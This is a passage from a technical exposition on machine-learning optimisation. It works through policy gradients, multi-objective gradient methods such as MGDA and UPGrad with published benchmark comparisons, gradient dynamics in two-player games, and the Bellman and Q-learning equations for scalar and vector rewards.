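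The average cross-entropy also limits how many mistakes there can be. If the predicted label is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy for that example is at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The share of wrong predictions is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69, and it approaches zero as the loss does.

When cross-entropy is above zero, it can rank two networks differently than accuracy does. Suppose one network gives three protons a probability of 0.51 each of being protons, and another gives them 0.99, 0.99 and 0.49. The first labels all three correctly and the second gets one wrong, but the average cross-entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.24 for the second. This is one reason engineers who train on cross-entropy may still choose among saved checkpoints by accuracy, which they can do because that choice requires no gradient.

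### Learning from a reward without differentiating it

In reinforcement learning, the reward often has no formula to smooth. It may come from a customer's rating, or from whether a piece of code passes its tests. The policy-gradient estimator that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE avoids this problem by differentiating the probabilities of the actions instead of the reward.

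Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, and R(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), where the sum runs over the actions. Only π depends on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ R(a)∇π(a). The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ln π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a)R(a)∇ln π(a) = E[R(a)∇ln π(a)]

The last expression is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the program can sample an action, observe the reward, and multiply the reward by the gradient of the action's log-probability. In a longer task, the return replaces the reward.

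Suppose the delivery robot now takes route A with probability p and route B otherwise. As before, p depends on a score z, and z is 0, so p is 0.5. If only punctuality counts, the rewards are 10 for A and 4 for B. The slope of ln p with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.5, and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −p = −0.5. When the robot takes A, the estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and when it takes B, it is 4 × (−0.5) = −2. The average is 1.5. Calculating the slope directly from J = 4 + 6p gives the same result, 6p(1 − p) = 1.5.

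Any single estimate is far off, but there is a standard remedy. Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average zero. With a baseline of 7, the rewards become 3 and −3, and the estimate is 1.5 whichever route the robot takes. (GRPO, a method for training language models, uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline.)

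The reward in this estimator is a multiplier, so it can be a vector. If safety is a second objective, the reward is (10, 0) for A and (4, 4) for B. Without a baseline, the estimates are (5, 0) and (−2, −2), which average (1.5, −1). The log-probability is a single number however many objectives there are, so one backward pass per sampled action is enough for all of them. For a batch, however, software usually multiplies each action's log-probability by its reward, adds up the results and runs one backward pass on the total, so keeping the objectives separate takes one pass per objective.

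Either way, the robot's owner would learn that raising z increases expected punctuality at a rate of 1.5 and lowers expected safety at a rate of 1. But z can only go up or down, and the estimator does not determine which direction to choose.

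## Gradient descent on several losses at once

With one loss, gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss with every sufficiently small step until the gradient reaches zero. With several losses, a step can lower some and raise others. Mathematicians have designed update rules that avoid this, with guarantees close to the single-loss guarantee.

### The guarantee for one loss

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Writing g for the gradient and ‖g‖² for its squared length, a step on such a loss satisfies

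L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + (β/2)η²‖g‖²

The second term on the right is the decrease in loss that the slope predicts, and the third is the most that curvature can offset. If the learning rate η is at most 1/β, curvature offsets at most half of that decrease, so the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖g‖².

The function w₁² + w₂² from the first gradient-descent example has β = 2. Its gradient at (−10, 2.8) has a squared length of 431.36, so a step with η = 0.1 must lower the function by at least 21.6, and the actual decrease was 38.8. The learning rate of 1.1, which made the function grow, is more than twice the limit of 0.5.

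The guarantee also limits how long the gradient can stay large. The total decrease in loss cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so after k steps the smallest gradient length so far is at most a constant divided by √k.

### When gradients conflict

Suppose two losses have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1) at the current parameters, so their sum has the gradient (−1, 1). Changing the parameters by a small step −ηd lowers each loss by about η times the dot product of d with that loss's gradient, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the dot product is negative, the loss rises. When d is (−1, 1), the dot products are −1 and 3, so the first loss rises by about η and the second falls by about 3η. The total falls, but the scalar guarantee covers only the total and not each loss.

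Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, as it is here, at −2. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, give the condition under which a small step against the sum raises loss i:

‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ·gⱼ < 0

where the sum runs over the other losses. For the first loss, this is 1 − 2 = −1.

Conflicting gradients don't always make a step raise one of the losses. The physicists' gradients, (4, 4) for the electron and (−6, −2) for the proton, have a dot product of −32, which cancels the electron gradient's squared length of 32. A step against the plain sum therefore leaves the electron's loss at exactly 4. Doubling the weight on the proton's loss would make the electron's loss rise.

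The designer may want such a rise. If the total is the real goal, raising one loss slightly is worthwhile when it lowers the other by three times as much. Khosrowshahli and colleagues caution against treating every conflict as a fault.

### Directions that lower every loss

A designer who has not decided how to trade off the losses may prefer a step that raises none of them. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) defines Jacobian descent as any method that computes the Jacobian, combines its rows into one direction, and steps against that direction. With one loss, this is ordinary gradient descent.

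One such rule is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which goes back to work by Jörg Fliege and Benar Svaiter in 2000 and by Jean-Antoine Désidéri in 2012. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, weights of a and 1 − a give (3a − 2, 1 − a), whose squared length is 10a² − 14a + 5. This is smallest at a = 0.7, so the direction is (0.1, 0.3). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate.

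Quinton and Rey's UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the original gradients, and then averages the results. Here g₁ becomes (0.2, 0.4), which is at right angles to g₂, and g₂ becomes (0, 1), which is at right angles to g₁. The average is (0.1, 0.7).

PCGrad, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, also removes the conflicting part of each gradient, but it handles the other gradients one at a time in random order and sums the results. With two losses, its update is exactly twice UPGrad's. With three or more, removing one conflict can create another, so a PCGrad step can still raise a loss.

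| Rule | Direction | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | 1, 1 | −1 | 3 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| UPGrad | (0.1, 0.7) | 1.5, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 3, 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The falls in loss are for a small step and are given in multiples of the learning rate η. They depend partly on the length of each direction, which the learning rate can change. For the same distance moved, MGDA lowers each loss by 0.32 units, while UPGrad lowers the first by 0.14 and the second by 0.71. Among steps of equal length, MGDA's makes the smaller of the two falls as large as possible.

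### Pareto stationarity and convergence

MGDA has the same guarantee as gradient descent on a single loss, with its direction d in place of the gradient. Every loss's gradient has a dot product of at least ‖d‖² with d. (If one had less, mixing a little more of it into the weighted average that gives d would make the average shorter, but d is already the shortest such average.) When η is at most 1/β for the most sharply curved loss, every loss therefore falls by at least (η/2)‖d‖² per step.

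When d is zero, the guarantee no longer implies any decrease. Such a point is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small step from it lowers every loss at once, to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With one loss, this means the gradient is zero. With two, it means the gradients point in opposite directions or at least one of them is zero.

Fliege, Vaz and Vicente proved in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (2018) that MGDA converges at the same rates as gradient descent on one loss. Their version starts each step with η = 1 and halves it until every loss has fallen far enough. After k steps, the shortest d so far has length at most a constant divided by √k, if at least one loss has a lower bound.

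The rates improve for convex losses, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. If the parameters converge, the gap between a weighted sum of the losses and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The weights in this sum are averages of those MGDA used along the way, so they are known only when training ends. If the losses are also strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the distance to the final parameters shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. In *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020), Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita obtained the same three rates for a wider class of losses, which may include a non-smooth convex term.

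A Pareto-stationary point can be a poor result. The physicists' line fits both particles perfectly at w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where both losses are zero, so no other setting is Pareto-optimal. Training starts with losses of 4 for the electron and 1 for the proton. With very small steps, MGDA lowers both by the same amount until they are about 3 and 0. The proton's gradient is then zero, so the shortest average of the two gradients is also zero and MGDA stops. Yet the electron's loss could still fall to zero without leaving the proton's any higher. Quinton and Rey give a simpler example, the losses x₁² and x₂². Their gradients never conflict, but MGDA can stop arbitrarily far from the only Pareto-optimal point.

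From the same start, UPGrad brings both of the physicists' losses down to zero. So does gradient descent on the plain sum. Quinton and Rey proved that with UPGrad the losses converge to a point on the Pareto front if:

- every loss is smooth and convex
- the front is closed and bounded, and every setting of the parameters has a Pareto-optimal one that is at least as good on every loss
- the learning rate is 1/(β√m) for m losses, where β now measures how fast the whole Jacobian can change
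- the weights that UPGrad gives to the gradients stay bounded during training.

The last condition depends on how training goes, so nobody can check it in advance from the losses alone. It is also not always necessary. In the physicists' example, the proton's loss falls faster than the electron's, so the proton's gradient also shrinks faster, and UPGrad has to multiply it by a weight that grows without limit to cancel the conflict. Both losses still go to zero.

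Neural networks have non-convex losses. For such losses, Quinton and Rey show only that UPGrad's updates shrink towards zero. Gradient descent on a single non-convex loss has a similar limitation, since it may stop at a point that is not a minimum.

### Which trade-off training reaches

Even when training reaches the Pareto front, the guarantees do not determine which point it reaches. Suppose a single parameter sets the temperature of a room. One person wants 20 degrees, another wants 22, and each person's loss is the squared difference between the room's temperature and the one they want. Every temperature from 20 to 22 is then Pareto-optimal.

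| Start | Plain sum | MGDA | UPGrad (η = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 degrees | 21 | 22 | 21.6 |
| 16 degrees | 21 | 20 | 20.4 |

The plain sum leads to 21 degrees from any start. With MGDA and UPGrad, the person whose preference is closer to the starting temperature does better, for no reason except where training began. Between 20 and 22 degrees the gradients point in opposite directions, so both methods stop there, and neither can move along the front to a better compromise. Quinton and Rey note that UPGrad can take preference weights in place of its plain average. In the room, such weights would affect the approach, but could not move the temperature once it was between 20 and 22. In a weighted sum, giving the first person three times the weight would lead to 20.5 degrees from any start. (Weighted sums do have a limit of their own, because on some fronts no choice of weights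 reaches certain trade-offs.)

The units of the losses can also affect where MGDA ends up, even though they don't affect which parameters are Pareto-optimal. If the physicists multiplied the proton's loss by 10, the losses would start at 4 and 10 instead of 4 and 1. MGDA would again lower them by equal amounts, to 0 and 6, so it would fit the electron perfectly instead of the proton.

A single number called a merit function can also measure how far the parameters are from the front, without any weights. At 24 degrees, the two people's losses are 16 and 4. Moving to 22 degrees would lower them by 12 and 4. The smaller reduction is 4, and no other temperature would make the smaller reduction larger, so the merit function is 4. Between 20 and 22 degrees it is zero, because no change in temperature lowers both losses.

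*SIMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks on a smooth approximation of a merit function. It first takes the logarithm of each loss, so multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the result. The method outperformed other ways of combining losses into one number and reached state-of-the-art results on multi-task benchmarks. However, a merit function is zero wherever no change can lower every loss at once. It would therefore be zero at the physicists' losses of 3 and 0, because a loss of zero cannot be lowered.

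### One scalar at a time

Every direction in the table of rules is a weighted sum of the gradients, so one backward pass can compute it once the weights are known. For UPGrad, the weights depend only on the dot products between the gradients. The matrix that holds these dot products is the Gramian, which in the example is

G = [1, −2; −2, 5]

with the squared lengths of the gradients on the diagonal. UPGrad's weights of 1.5 and 0.7 follow from these entries alone. The program can then treat the weights as constants and run an ordinary backward pass on the scalar 1.5L₁ + 0.7L₂, which returns (0.1, 0.7).

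This saves memory because the Gramian is small. The gradients of ten losses have 55 different dot products, whereas their Jacobian for a network with a billion parameters has 10 billion entries. Quinton and Rey compute the Gramian layer by layer, adding each layer's contribution and then discarding that layer's part of the Jacobian. In their tests, this used 87% to 93% less memory than storing the whole Jacobian and ran 42% to 89% faster. The program still has to backpropagate every loss to find the dot products, so the method takes more computation than training on one loss.

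Each update therefore uses the gradient of a scalar, but the scalar changes from step to step, and there may be no fixed function whose gradient gives all the updates. In a gradient with respect to w and b, the first entry must change with b at the same rate as the second changes with w. For UPGrad on the physicists' line, these rates are 0.8 and −2.4 while the gradients conflict, so the updates there are not the gradient of any fixed function. The plain sum of the losses still falls at every step because neither loss rises, but UPGrad does not follow that sum's gradient.

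### Comparisons with a weighted sum

Multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, is the main testing ground for these methods. The simplest alternative is to add up the tasks' losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared this plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and several other specialised optimisers. The comparison used three sets of image tasks and Meta-World, a reinforcement learning benchmark of simulated robot tasks. All the methods could use the same standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters.

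No specialised optimiser was consistently better than minimising the plain sum of the losses. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labels to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data as the plain sum. MGDA and two other methods took 1.05 to 2.4 times as long, because they used gradients with respect to the network's last shared layer instead of all its shared parameters. On the 50-task version of Meta-World, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and a third method took more than a week.

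In earlier work, PCGrad outperformed the plain sum on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues attribute this to a weak baseline that did not put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. They also suggest that specialised optimisers sometimes seem to help because many of them can stop before the total loss reaches a minimum, which reduces overfitting much as early stopping does. On CelebA, without any measures against overfitting, the plain sum quickly brought the training losses close to their lowest possible values, so conflict between the gradients was not what limited its performance.

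The study is stronger evidence against a large, general advantage over the plain sum than against small ones. The CelebA accuracies come from only three runs per method, and overlapping confidence intervals do not show that methods are equal. Kurin and colleagues say that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test.

A plain sum of losses can do badly when the tasks need different weights. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained one network on three tasks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and compared it with separate networks for each task. The shared network was on average 10.6% worse with equal weights, but 1.4% better with the best weights from 20 trials. On a larger driving dataset with two tasks, it was 1.1% worse with equal weights and 0.4% better with the best weights. Training with MGDA on that dataset made it 5.6% worse, and each training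 step took 1.16 seconds, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum.

Searching for weights this way takes 20 training runs, and picking the best of 20 may make the result look slightly better than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of good weights that could be measured during training. Across 19 sets of weights, the better ones gave the tasks gradients of similar length and kept the losses in balance. The angles between the gradients showed no such pattern, as expected, since a positive weight changes a gradient's length but not its direction. AutoScale measures signs like these in the first part of a training run, then sets the weights accordingly and keeps them fixed. Yang and colleagues report that it outperformed existing optimisers on all their datasets.

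Quinton and Rey also tried Jacobian descent on problems that normally have one loss. They treated the error on each training image as a separate loss and trained small networks on 1,024 images from each of six datasets. UPGrad lowered the average training loss faster than averaging the gradients did, even though averaging minimizes that loss directly. On new images, the two methods' accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point for five of the datasets. For the sixth, a set of satellite photographs, UPGrad reached 73.0% and averaging reached 68.5%. MGDA did much worse than averaging on all six, probably because a single image with a tiny gradient makes its whole step tiny.

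Khosrowshahli and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering image classification, cell images, image generation and drug design. These are some of their results. FID measures how much reconstructed images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Task and measure | Weighted sum | Gradient method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, two losses, FID | 79.0 | MGDA with rescaled gradients: 46.6 |
| Faces, two losses, FID | 79.0 | UPGrad: 122.0 |
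| Varied photographs, three losses, FID | 14.7 | UPGrad: 17.1 |
| Varied photographs, five losses, FID | 17.2 | UPGrad: 13.3 |
| 100 image classes, one loss each, accuracy | 42.5% | UPGrad: 42.9% |
| 100 image classes, one loss each, accuracy | 42.5% | MGDA: 29.2% |
| Molecules that meet all three criteria | 23.5% | Aligned-MTL: 54.1% |

The improvement from 79.0 to 46.6 is weak evidence for handling the gradients separately. This version of MGDA divides each gradient by the size of its loss, and during training it moved in the same direction as the weighted sum, differing only in the size of its steps. A weighted sum with a better learning rate might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this. Ordinary MGDA, without the rescaling, scored 296.2.

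In the classification test, most of the gain came from giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. Ordinary training reached 39.0% accuracy, the weighted sum with balanced classes reached 42.5%, and UPGrad added another 0.4 points.

The molecule result is the strongest in the table. The system modified 1,000 candidate drug molecules so that they would be easier to synthesise, bind better to a target protein and dissolve less readily in fat. Aligned-MTL, which makes the gradients equally long and perpendicular before adding them, more than doubled the share that met all three criteria. It did slightly worse than the single reward on ease of synthesis, at 72.6% against 77.9%, but much better on the other two. The single reward may not have had the best weights, since Khosrowshahli and colleagues did not search them exhaustively.

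The gradient methods took between 2% and 64% longer than the corresponding weighted sums. The smallest overheads were in the classification test, where the researchers' implementation made even the weighted sum about five times slower than ordinary training. These overheads are far below PCGrad's 35-fold slowdown on CelebA, partly because most of the tests had only two or three losses.

Another recent comparison also shows neither approach to be clearly better. *DeepMTL2R* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a library of 21 multi-task algorithms for ranking search results and compares six of them. The two best were a variant of MGDA, which uses a separate gradient for each loss, and weighted Chebyshev, which trains on a single number, the largest of the weighted losses. Going by these comparisons, an engineer would do well to start with a weighted sum and tune its weights and learning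 rate before taking on the extra computation of separate gradients.

### Two players with opposing losses

In all these cases, one set of parameters affects every loss, and a designer could add the losses up. Adding up the losses would defeat the purpose of some other training methods. Generative adversarial networks, for example, consist of a generator that makes artificial images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Each network has its own parameters and its own loss, which falls when the other network does worse.

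*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses a small version of this problem. One player controls the number x and wants to lower xy, while the other controls y and wants to lower −xy. The losses sum to zero, so the gradient of their sum is zero everywhere. Every point is Pareto-optimal because whatever one player gains the other loses, so MGDA and UPGrad would never leave the starting point. The game still has a natural solution, the equilibrium at (0, 0), where neither player can do better by changing only their own number.

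If both players take a gradient step at the same time, the update is

x(new) = x − ηy

y(new) = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the players are 1.6 units away after 100 steps and about 145 units away after 1,000. A smaller learning rate only slows the outward spiral. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the players diverge at any positive learning rate unless they start at the equilibrium.

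The scalar guarantee does not apply because no single function falls as the players move. With infinitely small steps, they would circle the equilibrium and return to where they started. A function that fell throughout the loop would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which is impossible because they are the same point. Each player has a scalar loss, and backpropagation computes its gradient as usual, but the other player's moves keep changing that loss.

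The players can reach the equilibrium with a different update. If they take turns, so that the second player responds to the new x, the average of their positions converges to the equilibrium. Their distance from it stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. Gidel and colleagues also study extrapolation, in which both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply them from the original position. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the players are less than 0.01 units from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps.

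Extrapolation needs two gradient computations per step, but a variant that reuses the gradient from the previous trial step needs only one. When Gidel and colleagues trained image generators with extrapolation and averaging, they improved on an earlier method by 4% to 6% on two standard measures of image quality.

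## Why the Bellman equation works for a single value

Gradient descent on one loss makes progress because a small enough step lowers the loss. Bellman updates, which have no loss to lower, converge because each update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together. With a scalar reward, this is true even of the update that takes a maximum.

### The two Bellman equations

Written out in full, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π is

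V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V^π(s′) ]

As before, R(s, a) is the expected reward and γ is the discount factor. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the next state is then s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The outer sum averages over actions, and the inner sum averages over next states.

In a small example with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in state s, where it can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in s. Leaving gives a reward of 0 and takes it to state g, where it receives a reward of 2 at every step forever. The value of g solves V = 2 + 0.9V, so it is 20. If the agent always stays, the value of s solves V = 1 + 0.9V, so it is 10. If it always leaves, the value of s is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it tosses a fair coin at every step in s to decide whether to stay, the equation is V = 0.5(1 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × 18, which gives about 17.27.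 These equations are linear, so a program that knows the rewards and probabilities can solve them directly.

The Bellman optimality equation replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′) ]

The quantity in brackets is the score of action a. In the example, V*(s) is 18, because leaving now scores 18, while staying one more step and then leaving scores 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The maximum makes the equation non-linear, so nothing yet guarantees that it has exactly one solution.

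### Why repeated updates converge

Let V and W be any two guesses at the value function, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. We apply the optimality update to both.

1. Pick a state and an action. The reward is the same under both guesses, so the action's two scores differ by γ times the average gap at the next state. An average cannot exceed the largest gap, so the scores differ by at most γd.
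2. Take the action with the highest score under V. Its score under W is at most γd lower, and the highest score under W is at least that good. The maximum under W is therefore at most γd below the maximum under V. Swapping V and W gives the same limit in the other direction.
3. This holds in every state, so the largest gap after the update is at most γd.

An operation that shrinks every gap by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use the same argument to prove that the Bellman update is a contraction. Taking the maximum cannot widen the gap, and discounting then shrinks it.

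The equation therefore has at most one solution. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so if V and W were both solutions, the gap d between them would be at most 0.9d, which is possible only if d is zero.

A solution also exists. If a program applies the update over and over, each round changes the estimates by at most γ times as much as the round before. The changes shrink geometrically, so the estimates settle at a limit, and that limit satisfies the equation. (Stefan Banach proved the general version of this result in 1922.) Because the gap to V* also shrinks by a factor of γ each time, the error after k rounds obeys

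largest error after k rounds ≤ γᵏ × largest initial error

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, 44 rounds of updates cut the error a hundredfold, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097, but with γ = 0.99 it takes 459 rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the more weight an agent gives to later rewards, the less each update shrinks the error. The number of rounds needed for a given reduction does not depend on the number of states, although each round takes longer when there are more states.

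### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration repeatedly applies the optimality update to every state, and each round is called a sweep. The example below starts with all values at zero.

| Sweep | Score for staying | Score for leaving | Value of s | Value of g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 |
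| 44 | 17.01 | 17.81 | 17.81 | 19.81 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The greedy choice switches to leaving at the third sweep, once g's reward has propagated to s, and it never switches back. The estimate for s is still 14.58 too low at that point, so a program can find the best policy long before it has an accurate estimate of that policy's value.

A bad starting guess delays the switch but does not prevent it. If the program starts with 100 for s and 0 for g, staying looks better for 24 sweeps, and leaving looks better from the 25th on.

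The stopping rule does not require V*, because the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last sweep. For γ = 0.9, that factor is 9. The largest change in the third sweep was 1.62, for g, so the error was at most 14.58, which is also the actual error in this example.

Policy iteration is an alternative that works with whole policies. It solves the fixed-policy equation for the current policy, switches to the highest-scoring action in each state, and repeats. If the starting policy is "always stay", the first step gives s a value of 10. Staying then scores 10 and leaving scores 18, so the policy changes to "always leave". The second round doesn't change the policy, so the method stops. Chen and colleagues give the same error bound for both methods, though policy iteration takes more computation per round.

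### What the scalar maximum provides

The convergence proof shows that V* is the only solution of an equation. It remains to show that no policy can do better.

A policy that takes a highest-scoring action in every state earns V*, because V* then satisfies that policy's own Bellman equation, which also has only one solution. No other policy earns more. Applying the optimality update to any policy's values cannot lower them, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. Later updates cannot lower them either, because raising the estimates never lowers a score. The values therefore rise or stay level as they converge to V*.

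With scalar values, one policy is best from every state at once. The order on policies doesn't guarantee this, because two policies may each be better from a different state. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) defines an optimal policy as one whose value function is a greatest element, meaning it is at least as good as every other at every state. Such a policy exists because the agent can make the best choice in each state separately without worsening the choice in any other. When two policies are each better from different states, a third policy therefore matches or beats both from every state.

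The optimal policy does not need randomness. As Feinstein and colleagues explain, the score of a random action is a weighted average of the scores of the actions it mixes, so it cannot exceed the best of them. In the example, the agent that tosses a coin gets 17.27, while the agent that always leaves gets 18.

The policy also doesn't need memory. Once the agent is in g, the best way to continue is the same however it got there, provided that the state records everything relevant to what happens next. The policy can also be stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every step, because an agent in a given state faces the same endless discounted problem at every step. With a deadline, the agent would need to know how many steps are left, though it still wouldn't need a record of its past. The second sweep in the table gives the best discounted total over two steps, and the third gives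 the best over three, so an agent in s should stay if it has two steps left and leave if it has three.

Any problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. It may have several. If γ were 0.5, for example, always staying and always leaving would both be worth 2. But all optimal policies have the same values, so a program can store one number per state without first choosing a policy. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, and value iteration finds an optimal one while storing 1,000 numbers.

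### Q-learning

Value iteration requires the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, learns from experience instead. It stores one number for each state-action pair, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The true values satisfy

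Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) maxᵦ Q*(s′, b)

where b runs over the actions available in the next state. This is the optimality equation again, but the maximum is now inside the average over next states. One observed reward and one observed next state therefore give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side for the current table. After each step the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards that sample:

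Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) ]

Suppose the agent already knows that g is worth 20 but has Q(s, leave) = 0. With a learning rate η of 0.5, leaving once raises the estimate to 9, and leaving again raises it to 13.5. To act greedily, the agent only has to compare the stored numbers for its current state.

The maximum also lets the agent learn about the best policy while following a different one, such as choosing actions at random. With a finite table, the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges from a single stream of experience.

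When the estimates are noisy, taking the maximum tends to overestimate the value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5, and the update passes this overestimate on to earlier states. Chen and colleagues measure the effect for an agent with a simulator. With one action per state, where there is nothing to maximise, this kind of learning is close to the best possible. With two or more, plain Q-learning can need roughly 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the best methods, which is 10 times as many for γ = 0.9 and 100 times as many for γ = 0.99.

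Most large problems have too many states for a table. A deep Q-network estimates the action values with a neural network instead, and the tabular guarantee does not automatically carry over. Correcting one estimate changes the shared parameters, which changes other estimates too. Suppose an approximation with a single parameter w gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and an update with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 1.08. If the program updates only the first state, any nonzero w grows in magnitude without limit.

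That example has no choice of action, so the maximum is not the cause of the problem. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) addresses the fixed-policy version of this problem by reweighting the data so that the updates contract again.

The maximum causes further difficulties. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) study estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which are much simpler than neural networks. They construct a case where the right weights would reproduce Q* exactly, yet the equation that Q-learning is meant to solve has two solutions. In ten runs from the same starting point, nine converged to one solution and the tenth approached a different point.

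*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes one partial remedy, a provably stable variant for estimates that are weighted sums of features. It limits the size of the estimates and computes its targets from a separate copy of the parameters. Its accuracy still depends on how well the features can represent the values.

### The step that needs a scalar

Suppose the two rewards in the small example measure different things, such as punctuality and safety. Staying in s gives a reward of (1, 0), leaving gives (0, 0), and each step in g gives (0, 2).

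Evaluating a fixed policy is no harder than before, because a program can solve the equation for V^π one entry at a time. Always staying is worth (10, 0), always leaving is worth (0, 18), and tossing a coin at every step is worth (0.91, 16.36). The entries of each vector sum to the scalar values 10, 18 and 17.27, because the original example added these two objectives together. The update for each entry is also a contraction with factor γ, so repeated updates converge. Feinstein and colleagues prove the equation for vector costs, including for policies that change over time, and Mifrani uses the same recursion for total rewards over a fixed number of steps.

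Value iteration can complete only one sweep. Starting from zero, staying scores (1, 0) and leaving scores (0, 0), so staying dominates. In the second sweep, staying scores (1.9, 0) and leaving scores (0, 1.8). Neither dominates, so there is no greatest score to store. Policy iteration has the same problem at its improvement step, because it can evaluate a policy but cannot always identify a best action.

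The program could take the maximum of each entry separately. That update is still a contraction, so it converges, giving (10, 18) for s. But no policy achieves (10, 18), because the agent would have to stay forever to get the 10 and leave at once to get the 18.

Choosing one whole vector by a complete order avoids that mismatch within each update, but can break the contraction. Suppose the program ranks vectors lexicographically, by first entry and then by second. It picks (1.00, 0) over (0.99, 10), but if the 1.00 drops to 0.98, it picks (0.99, 10) instead. A change of 0.02 in one score has moved the second entry of the result from 0 to 10. A scalar maximum always equals the score of an available action and never moves by more than the largest change in any score.

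Bellman updates therefore need a scalar value only when they keep one best value per state. Set-valued Bellman equations don't need a scalar because they keep many values per state.

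## The Bellman equation when values are vectors

In the stay-or-leave example with vector rewards, value iteration stopped at its second sweep because neither (1.9, 0) nor (0, 1.8) was the best score for s. A program can continue if it stores both vectors. Each state then has a set of vectors instead of one value, and the Bellman update maps these sets to new sets.

### White's equations

The decision theorist Douglas White proposed this approach in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). Mifrani restates his equations for a fixed number of steps without discounting:

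U_N(s) = { R_N(s) }

U_t(s) = ND( ⋃ₐ { R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) uₛ′ : uₛ′ ∈ U_{t+1}(s′) } )

U_t(s) is the set of vectors for state s at step t, and R_N(s) is a final reward for ending in s. The symbol ⋃ pools the vectors for all actions, and ND deletes every vector that another one in the pool dominates. A program works backwards from the end:

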